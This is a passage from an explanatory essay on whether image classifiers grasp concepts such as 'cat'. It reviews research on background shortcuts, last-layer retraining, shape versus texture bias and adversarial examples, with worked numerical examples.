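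| Test photographs | Background rule | Face rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training: 90% of cats indoors, 90% of dogs outdoors | 90% | 85% |
| Balanced: half of each animal indoors | 50% | 85% |
| Reversed: 10% of cats indoors, 10% of dogs outdoors | 10% | 85% |

The background rule fails on the reversed photographs because the probability that an indoor animal is a cat has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. But it is the better rule on the training photographs, so gradient descent favours it.

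A network can combine the two rules. If they make mistakes independently, the best weight for each is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 for the background and ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for the face. When both indicate "cat", the weights add up to 3.93, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. When they disagree, the network follows the background rule, but with a probability of only 61%. The average loss is about 0.22 with both rules, compared with 0.33 for the background alone and 0.42 for the face alone, so training to reduce the loss favors keeping the face detector.

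However, the combined network gives the same labels as the background rule, because it follows the background whenever the face and background conflict. It would also score 90%, 50% and 10%, so its accuracy wouldn't show that it had a face detector. In a real network, features vary in strength, so a very clear face could outweigh a slightly indoor-looking background, but accuracy could still fail to reveal the face detector.

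### When is it wrong to use the background?

People use backgrounds too. Someone who sees a dim shape on a sofa may reasonably guess that it is a cat, and a classifier that will only sort photographs from the website that supplied its training data should use the background if the aim is fewer mistakes. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures whose backgrounds had nothing to do with their labels. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs than a network trained in the usual way, though it did much better with strange backgrounds.

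Using the background is a fault if the classifier will be used where the usual connection between background and animal fails, such as in a veterinary clinic where every animal is photographed on the same steel table. It is also a fault if the background outweighs an animal in plain view. The combined network above would still label a clearly visible dog "cat" if the dog were indoors, whereas a person who guessed "cat" from a dim shape would change their mind once the light came on and they saw a dog.

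This second failure is more serious for the question of understanding, because on most accounts that philosophers have proposed, knowing what a cat is includes knowing that it stays a cat when it goes outside. A good model of cats might still include the fact that they are often indoors.

### Clever Hans, the husky and the horse

Researchers often compare classifiers that use shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that had apparently learned to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that a careful examination found Hans's actual skill was responding to subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions. When he couldn't see a face, he couldn't answer. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* presents as a legend the popular story of an American military system that learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead of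 finding tanks.

The best-known example with animals is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made faulty in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to test LIME, their method for explaining a classifier's predictions. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model that shows which parts mattered most. The researchers picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, on the output of an early layer of a ready-made network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

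Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Freiesleben cites this experiment as a case of networks failing because of shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how often that happens when nobody sets it up deliberately. It shows that people trained in the subject can miss a shortcut even after seeing two mistakes that point to it.

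*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a shortcut that nobody had planted. The researchers studied a deep neural network and a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older statistical method. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very well on the usual test. To find out how, the researchers worked backwards from each score and divided it among the pixels. A heatmap of these shares indicates which parts of the photograph contributed most to the score.

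The heatmap for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, but the one for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, but hardly changed the deep network's answer. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

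The deep network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps by hand. They found it with a program that grouped similar heatmaps. The network accepted only square images, so software had filled in the borders of photographs that were not square. In pictures of aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to identify aeroplanes. Changing the filling strongly affected its answers.

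But heatmaps can mislead. Freiesleben and König (2023) warn in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that researchers often favour explanations that look right to people, whether or not they are faithful to the model. A heatmap centred on a cat's face is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises cats by their faces. The Ferrari experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed only the suspected feature, and the label changed with it.

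### Moving the animal

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without first guessing which feature is at fault, by testing a classifier under a distribution shift, which is a change between the training data and later data. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) did this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with camera traps, cameras in the wild that take a picture when something moves or gives off heat. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. They used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest, with 15 kinds of animal, including bobcats and coyotes. They trained a CNN on images from ten of the places, then tested it on images from other days at the same places and from nine new places.

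The network misclassified 19% of the images from familiar places and 41% of those from new places, although the species were the same and occurred in broadly similar proportions. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the surroundings had made the task harder. But the error rate still more than doubled in new places, so background scenery probably wasn't the whole problem. The lighting, type of camera and usual angle also varied from place to place, and they affect the animal's pixels too.

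Beery and colleagues also gave three photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled the cows in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. Its top five labels for one beach photograph included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and its top five for another included "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are weak evidence, but they illustrate the effect that the camera-trap experiment measured.

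Xiao and colleagues isolated the influence of the background more directly, by cutting objects out and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, birds, insects and vehicles (but not cats), and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks identified the missing object 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

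They then tested ordinary networks on whole objects against new backgrounds. To rule out clumsy pasting as the cause of the mistakes, they compared two sets of pasted pictures. In one, each object had a background from another photograph of its own class, so a dog might appear where a different dog had been. In the other, the background came from a random class. One common CNN, trained on the nine classes, had 89.9% accuracy on the first set and 75.6% on the second. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower with random backgrounds across all the networks trained this way, and 6 to 14 points lower for networks trained on the full ImageNet collection.

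The network did worse when the backgrounds were chosen to mislead it. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background made it label 52% of pictures of other things as insects. The researchers estimated that the network needed the background to classify about 35% of ordinary test images correctly. More accurate networks tended to be better at using backgrounds but also less easily misled when the background changed, so accuracy and use of the object can evidently improve together.

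Another method adds random noise to the regions of an image that researchers have identified as spurious and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), doing this for one background feature of loggerhead turtle photographs reduced a CNN's accuracy from 97% to 23%.

### Newer measurements

Karl Li tested 40 ImageNet classifiers, including CNNs and vision transformers, in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (November 2026). He pasted cut-out objects of eight kinds, including cats and dogs, onto eight kinds of background, using 100 objects of each kind. A classifier's answer was whichever of the eight kinds of object it gave the highest probability. Li reports results for each kind of object for half of the classifiers. The table shows how their average accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with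 accuracy on the same objects against plain grey.

| Background | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | −23.9 | +0.3 |
| Sea | −23.7 | +0.4 |
| Snow | −20.3 | +0.4 |
| Tree | −14.1 | −0.1 |
| Building | −13.5 | −2.1 |
| Clouds | −8.0 | +0.2 |
| Sky | −6.2 | −0.4 |
| Concrete wall | −2.0 | −1.6 |

The results for cats look much like the worked example of indoor cats, since grass made cats hardest to recognize and a wall interfered least. The results for dogs are harder to interpret. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog and only a few kinds of cat, and Li's score for "dog" adds up the probabilities of all the breeds. The classifier may therefore label an animal it can't identify as a dog on any background, so a high score for dogs isn't good evidence that it understands them better than cats.

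Li then gave each kind of object a different background, choosing the arrangement that was hardest for these 20 classifiers, and tested it on other classifiers. On new photographs, 14 of those others averaged 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random arrangements. Aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference. Classifiers with different designs shared some weaknesses, which suggests that these weaknesses come largely from the training photographs. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) had similarly found that 89 models tended to depend most on spurious features for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between models.

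Training on captions has not removed the problem. The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting water birds and land birds onto scenes of water or land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but only 70.1% of the same birds on land. Captions rarely mention the scenery, so if the pictures captioned "landbird" mostly show land, training can connect the word to the land as well as the bird. *SAGE* (2025) describes how such models then match a water bird on land with the description "a photo of a landbird".

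The cause of a classifier's errors can be harder to identify in real photographs. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that every CLIP model tested was over 5 percentage points less accurate on animals in uncommon settings than on the same kinds of animal in common ones. For some models, gaps of about 6 and 10 points remained almost unchanged when the animals were isolated from their backgrounds, so the background could not be the only cause. Photographs taken in unusual places may also differ in how far away the animal is or how it is standing.

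According to *From What to How* (2025), CLIP models are more robust to spurious visual features than linear classifiers are, and larger CLIP models do better than smaller ones. But they do worse when the image contains writing or the label is ambiguous, like "crane". *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides a test for language models with image input, made of questions about real images. Extra training on artificial examples of spurious features also helped models with kinds that the training had not included. Still, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that these models may rely on the background even when the object in question is missing from the picture.

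### Why training favours easy features

In the worked example, the background was the more accurate cue. But networks often rely on a simple feature rather than a more complicated one that predicts the label at least as well. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

Gradient descent is part of the explanation. A single colour filter in the first layer can respond to a green lawn, while a detector for cats' faces needs several layers working together. The weights on the lawn can therefore become useful much sooner, which leaves less error for other features to correct. If the network gives a photograph of an indoor cat a 0.5 probability of being a cat, the error is 0.5. If the background raises that probability to 0.9, the error falls to 0.1, and the photograph increases the weight on the face by only a fifth as much.

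Photographs that break the pattern help the network keep learning about faces. Suppose the network relies on the background and 100 of 1,000 cats are outdoors. It gives each outdoor cat a probability of only 0.1, a shortfall of 0.9, while the shortfall for each of the 900 ordinary photographs is 0.1. Together, the 100 exceptions therefore strengthen the face detector as much as the 900 ordinary photographs do (100 × 0.9 = 900 × 0.1). Without exceptions, the network could reduce the loss almost to zero using the background alone, and training would do very little to teach it about faces.

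Khurshudov's 2015 essay *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* makes a similar point about a sofa that several image classifiers took for a big cat. Spots are easy for a CNN's small filters to detect, they appear on a leopard in any pose, and ImageNet has too few spotted sofas to make them a costly guide. (How far networks depend on texture in general is a separate question.)

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested how exceptions to a spurious correlation affect what a network learns. They used images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn, and the bottom half showed something harder, such as a car or a truck. The bottom half always determined the correct label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network relied completely on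 the digit and got 0% right on test images where the halves disagreed. When the digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of the training images, the network learned the bottom half well too.

### Retraining the last layer

The same researchers asked whether networks that rely on a shortcut have failed to learn the real feature, or have learned it but given it too little weight. They used the Waterbirds dataset, in which 95% of the training pictures show a bird on its matching background. The two matching groups, land birds on land and water birds on water, had 3,498 and 1,057 pictures, while the two mismatched groups had only 184 and 56. Failures in such small groups barely lower average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

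Kirichenko and colleagues trained a CNN in the usual way, then replaced its last layer, which turns features into scores. They trained the new layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group and kept the rest of the network fixed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had helped on typical pictures. In the worked example, retraining on balanced photographs would similarly reduce the background's weight from 2.20 to zero, keep the face's weight at 1.73, and produce 85% accuracy in every group.

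So the network already had most of what it needed to recognise the birds. The researchers also showed the birds on plain grey to a network whose last layer they had not retrained. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the normal test pictures. Another network, trained without any mismatched birds, got 38.4% on the normal pictures and 94% on grey. Both networks had represented the birds and could use that representation when nothing else outweighed it. However, they had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may not have learned all of these features from Waterbirds. The networks trained on the two-part images started from scratch, and a new last layer could still usually recover the harder feature, though not when the digit perfectly predicted the label and the other half showed cars and trucks.

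This makes it harder to say what a shortcut reveals about understanding. On an ability-based account, retraining gave the network a new ability, or at least made an existing one much more robust. On a model-based account, very little changed, because all the layers that process the image stayed the same. The original network resembles the person who has Newton's law in their head but regularly misapplies it.

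Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. The method also requires someone to assemble balanced pictures, which Kirichenko and colleagues could do because they already knew that the background doesn't affect whether a duck is a water bird.

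## Do image classifiers recognise shape or only texture?

A classifier that ignores the background could recognise an animal by its shape or only by its fur. People can recognise a cat from a few lines on paper, with no fur or colour. A network that needed fur to recognise a cat would be missing something that seems central to what cats look like. Shape here means an object's contours, including those inside its outline, and texture means a repeating surface pattern, such as tabby stripes.

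Researchers at first widely assumed that CNNs build up shapes, from edges to ears to whole animals. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reported that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and could explain many human judgements about shapes. But other experiments suggested that networks might not need whole shapes. One CNN could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain most objects. The right label, out of a thousand in ImageNet, was still among its five best guesses 70% of the time.

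### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture by making pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, choosing only pictures that four well-known CNNs classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 "cue-conflict" images in 16 categories, including cats and dogs.

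In their best-known example, a CNN called ResNet-50 labelled an ordinary photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability and a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. It gave the cat repainted in elephant skin probabilities of 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% for black swan. These total 99.9%, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. The close-up had produced the same three labels in the same order.

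Human volunteers saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues scored people and networks with a measure called shape bias:

```
                      answers matching the shape
shape bias  =  ------------------------------------------
               answers matching the shape or the texture
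```

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images and gives the shape's label for 200, the texture's label for 600 and some other label for 200. Its shape bias is 200 / 800, or 25%, because the calculation excludes the 200 answers that match neither cue.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that CNNs relied on texture because it was usually enough to label the training photographs correctly. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was less accurate on normal photographs than a network trained on them (60.2%, compared with 76.1%), but a network trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on the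 normal ones reached 76.7%. All three networks had the same design, so a CNN can evidently learn to prefer shape if its training rewards that.

### Outlines and scrambled parts

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another, such as a camel with zebra stripes. They showed 40 of these pictures to VGG-19, a CNN. Its first choice was the shape's label for 5 pictures, the texture's label for 4, and neither for the other 31. It gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals. This may be because manufactured objects such as teapots have more distinctive outlines than animals such as otters, whose outlines also change as they move.

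The networks that Baker and colleagues tested could classify some plain silhouettes, but not outline drawings or glass figurines. The researchers also scrambled the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. People then recognised only 28% of them, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers kept the overall shape but altered small details of the contour, the networks failed and people had no difficulty.

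Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks used local shape, such as the angle at the tip of an ear, but not global shape, the arrangement of the parts. If so, a network that gives more weight to shape than to fur might still recognise a cat by its ears, eyes and paws without using how they are arranged.

### Removing one cue at a time

A network that follows texture when the cues conflict may still be able to use shape, just as a network that follows the background can have a good face detector. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the elephant-skin test confuses the cue a network prefers with the cue it needs. They also object to how Geirhos and colleagues carried out the test:

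- The repainting transferred colours and bits of contour along with the texture.
- It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of the texture to respond to.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

The second objection has independent support. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as it does when researchers train a network on repainted pictures.

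Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the nine pieces. They disrupted local shape the same way with a 6-by-6 grid, whose 36 pieces are small enough to break up many of the object's parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took part, choosing from written labels instead of icons. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

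| | Nine pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 classified images fairly well with much of the texture removed, but very badly when they were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training makes them less dependent on it. CLIP, which learned from captions, came closest to people.

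The columns aren't fully comparable, because the methods remove different amounts. The researchers measured that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might have reduced accuracy more. But shuffling keeps the texture inside each piece, so a network that used only texture should have kept most of its accuracy, and the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of it. Some of that loss may come from the artificial edges between the pieces, though these edges affected the better-trained networks much less.

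The results fit those of Baker and colleagues better than the title suggests. In both studies, basic CNNs did reasonably well when large parts were in the wrong places and badly when the parts themselves were damaged.

### Could people see the textures?

Geirhos and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that many of their images seemed hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. This makes the human shape bias of 95.9% less impressive, since people could hardly choose a texture that they couldn't identify.

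Kim and colleagues also criticise the scoring. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although it is ten times better at recognising both. The original test also counts only the labels in its 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records the answer as "cat", because rabbits are not in any of the categories. With all thousand ImageNet labels available, CNNs on average identified the shape in only 4% of the original images and the texture in 21%.

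Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. A shape picture has white contours on black, and a texture picture is made of rearranged patches from inside an object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, though this task is easier because no second cue interferes. For each picture, a network gets 1 point if it ranks the correct label first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and its score for each cue is the average. If it ranks "clock" first, second and fourth for three shape pictures of clocks, its shape score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

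The new scores change the ranking of models. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original images but 0.49 on the new ones, which means almost no preference. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to images had some of the highest shape biases on the old test, but they recognise neither shape nor texture better than the standard network. Training on blended or partly masked photographs improves recognition of both. Swin and CMT, two transformer designs that are better at combining local details, score higher on shape than a plain vision transformer, an advantage that the old test did not show. Networks that were better at recognising shape and texture also tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs.

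However, the shape pictures show things with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, while the texture pictures show things like strawberries and cheetahs. So the test can show whether a network can use each cue, but not which one it would follow for a cat. Kim and colleagues also defend their test partly by saying that it matches their expectations about which kinds of training should favour shape, and those expectations could be wrong.

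### Newer models and the old score

Shape bias is still the most widely reported measure, and some newer models have human-level scores. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that its very large model, ViT-22B, used shape and texture more like people do than any earlier model had. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) then reported even higher scores for models that generate images from text.

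To classify a picture with Imagen or Stable Diffusion, Jaini and colleagues added random noise to it and had the model restore it once for each label, using the prompt "A bad photo of a cat", then the same prompt with "dog", and so on. They took the label whose restoration came closest to the original as the answer. Parti, a third model, calculates how probable the picture is given each description.

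| Classifier | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% |
| People (average) | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| Parti | 92% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% |
| Large vision transformer (ViT-L) | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% |

The two CLIP scores come from the same network. Combining 80 wordings for each label, instead of using one, lowered its shape bias by 23 points but raised its accuracy on a range of distorted images from 55% to 71%. So the score depends on the wording of the labels as well as on what the network has learned about images, and a lower score can go with better recognition. In language models that accept images, prompts also influence which cue the model relies on more, according to work by Gavrikov and colleagues cited in *Semantic Apertures* (2026).

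The image generators' high scores may come from learning to restore noisy pictures. Noise hides fine detail, so a model doing this has to rely on coarse structure. Jaini and colleagues found that adding the same kind of noise to a ResNet-50's training pictures raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%, with almost no change in its accuracy on distorted images. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that blurring the input to ordinary classifiers partly reproduces the generators' advantage. In their own experiments, they kept the network design and data the same and varied only how much the training rewarded modelling the images rather than predicting the labels. Shape bias was closest to the human level with a mixture of the two.

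### The same pieces, two animals

Hiding the texture can raise shape bias without making a network any better at perceiving whole shapes. Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which hiding the texture wouldn't help. They used an image generator to make 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so only the arrangement shows which animal it is. The test has 72 such pairs of pictures, drawn from nine kinds of animal that include cats, and a network gets credit only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. Random guessing would get about one pair in 81 right.

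The best networks came close to human performance. SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and text much as CLIP was, got 77.8% of the pairs right, and a version of DINOv2, which learned from images without any labels, got 61.1%. A vision transformer trained on labels got only 23.6%, although it was about as accurate as SigLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 got 16.7%.

The successful networks probably didn't rely on the edges where neighbouring pieces meet, because CNNs that process only small patches could use those edges too, and they got at most 5.5%. Doshi and colleagues also prevented patches in DINOv2's middle layers from using information from more than one or two patches away, and its score collapsed. Blocking information from the nearest patches instead made little difference, so the network was relating distant parts of the picture to each other.

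Training on repainted pictures, which had nearly quadrupled ResNet-50's shape bias, had little or no effect on its arrangement score. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the arrangement score was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. The arrangement score also predicted much better whether a network relies on the object instead of the background, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

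Success with rearranged pieces doesn't extend to every image that has to be seen as a whole. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image-capable language models on pictures that people have to piece together. When the picture was reduced to sparse black-and-white contours, the best model named 88% of the animals, compared with 71% for people. When the animal was blended into a scene, such as a landscape whose features also form an animal, no model named more than about 5%, while people named 80%. Only seven people took part, so the human figures are rough, but that can't explain a gap of about 75 points.

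Newer models were not reliably better. When the animals were made of typed symbols, GPT-5.1 named 45% and its successor GPT-5.5 only 1%, even though both recognised about 80% of ordinary animal photographs. The models had to describe each picture with only a hint about what kind of thing to look for, so some failures may reflect what they described rather than what they could recognise. But three models also did far worse than people when given the same questions.

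### What shape has to do with the concept of a cat

Preferring texture doesn't in itself show that a network lacks the concept of a cat. A cat has fur because it is a cat, so fur, unlike the sofa, isn't a spurious cue on a causal definition. Texture can also be better evidence than shape. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard CNN with one modified to favour shape. The modified network did slightly better on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much worse at telling dog breeds apart (45.0% against 71.5%). On Millikan's view of concepts as abilities, recognising cats by their fur is some evidence of having the concept.

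A network that can recognise cats only by their fur would miss a hairless sphynx and might label a tabby-patterned rug "cat". A network that can also use shape recognises cats more robustly, which matters on ability-based accounts of understanding. On model-based accounts, the test with rearranged pieces is better evidence than shape bias. A network can pass that test only if it represents how an animal's parts fit together, which is at least part of a model of what cats look like.

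Even a perfect score on these tests would not show whether a network meets most of the philosophers' other requirements. For example, a bronze statue can have exactly the same shape as a cat, and the tests don't measure whether a network can distinguish something that looks like a cat from an actual cat.

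## What do invisible changes to an image reveal?

The experiments on backgrounds, fur and shape changed pictures in ways that anyone could see. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a network mislabels it. In the best-known case, a network recognised a panda but labelled the same photograph "gibbon" after researchers added a faint pattern. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the pattern changed the pixels by less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, so a standard image file couldn't store it.

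Random noise that faint would hardly ever change the label, but an adversarial pattern does because all its tiny changes shift the scores in the same direction. A very simple network might calculate the cat score minus the dog score as a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph, each between 0 and 1, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1. If the difference for a photograph of a dog is −1.5, softmax turns it into 82% dog. Moving every number by 0.01 in whichever direction favours "cat" adds only 0.001 to the difference each time, but 3.07 in total, and the output becomes 83% cat. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the difference by about 0.06.

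Sceptics take such mistakes as evidence that networks don't understand what they classify. Someone who calls a dog a cat, when the dog looks exactly as it did a moment ago, apparently doesn't know what a cat is. Fodor could excuse a person who mistook a cat for a meatloaf at a glance, but the network received the whole image and often gives its wrong answer with high confidence. In Freiesleben's version of the argument, nobody could fool networks this way if the networks had learned all the concepts that people use and no others.

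How much this proves depends on what the alterations change. If they only trigger a fault in the network, its answer has nothing to do with cats. But they might change something that differs between photographs of cats and dogs, even though people can't see it.

### Useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the alterations exploit real, predictive patterns. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. They rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label *y* is +1 for one (say, cats) and −1 for the other (dogs). Their two main definitions are:

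```
useful:            average of  y · f(x)  ≥  ρ,                  with ρ > 0

robustly useful:   average of  [ min over δ of  y · f(x + δ) ]  ≥  γ,   with γ > 0
```

Here δ is any alteration small enough to be allowed, and "min" selects the most damaging one. Suppose a feature based on ears is +1 for 90% of cats and −1 for 90% of dogs, with the signs reversed for the rest. The average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the feature is useful. If no allowed alteration can change the feature's value by more than 0.1, the average stays at 0.7 or higher, so the feature is also robustly useful.

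A feature based on a faint pattern of pixels might be right 80% of the time, which gives an average of 0.6. If an allowed alteration can switch its value between +1 and −1, the most damaging alterations make it wrong every time, and the average falls to −1. This feature is useful but non-robust, and an attacker can use it to make the network misclassify images.

Ordinary training reinforces both kinds of feature, because both help to predict the label. Adversarial training gives the network altered photographs with their correct labels, so features that an alteration can reverse no longer help.

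To show that the data matter too, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training photographs, keeping mainly the features that network relied on. A new network, trained on the rebuilt photographs in the ordinary way, classified 48.2% of test photographs correctly under a weak attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the originals.

### Dogs labelled "cat"

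Their most surprising experiment had five steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a new label for each training photograph and alter the photograph slightly, until the network gives it that label.
3. Store the altered photograph with the new label. To a person it looks like a plain mistake, such as a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a second network from scratch on these photographs alone.
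5. Test the second network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The researchers did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and with ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animals. The largest change they allowed to a CIFAR-10 picture would move each number by just over two brightness steps if spread evenly. In one version they chose the new labels at random, and in another they gave each class the label of the next class on the list. The table shows how often the networks classified ordinary photographs correctly.

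| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Nine kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most striking because everything visible in the training images taught the network the wrong answers. Judging by the order in which the researchers list the nine animals, they labelled every dog "cat" and every insect "dog". The second network never saw a correctly labelled dog, yet it classified most ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the first network associated with each animal. These patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs, because they helped the second network in the test.

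To check what the network had learned, the researchers counted how often it gave the shifted label that had been paired with the visible object in training. On CIFAR-10, it gave the shifted label for 16.2% of ordinary photographs and the correct one for 43.7%. The researchers also repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained network altering the images. Such a network depends much less on non-robust features, so its alterations should contain few of them. A network trained on these images gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%.

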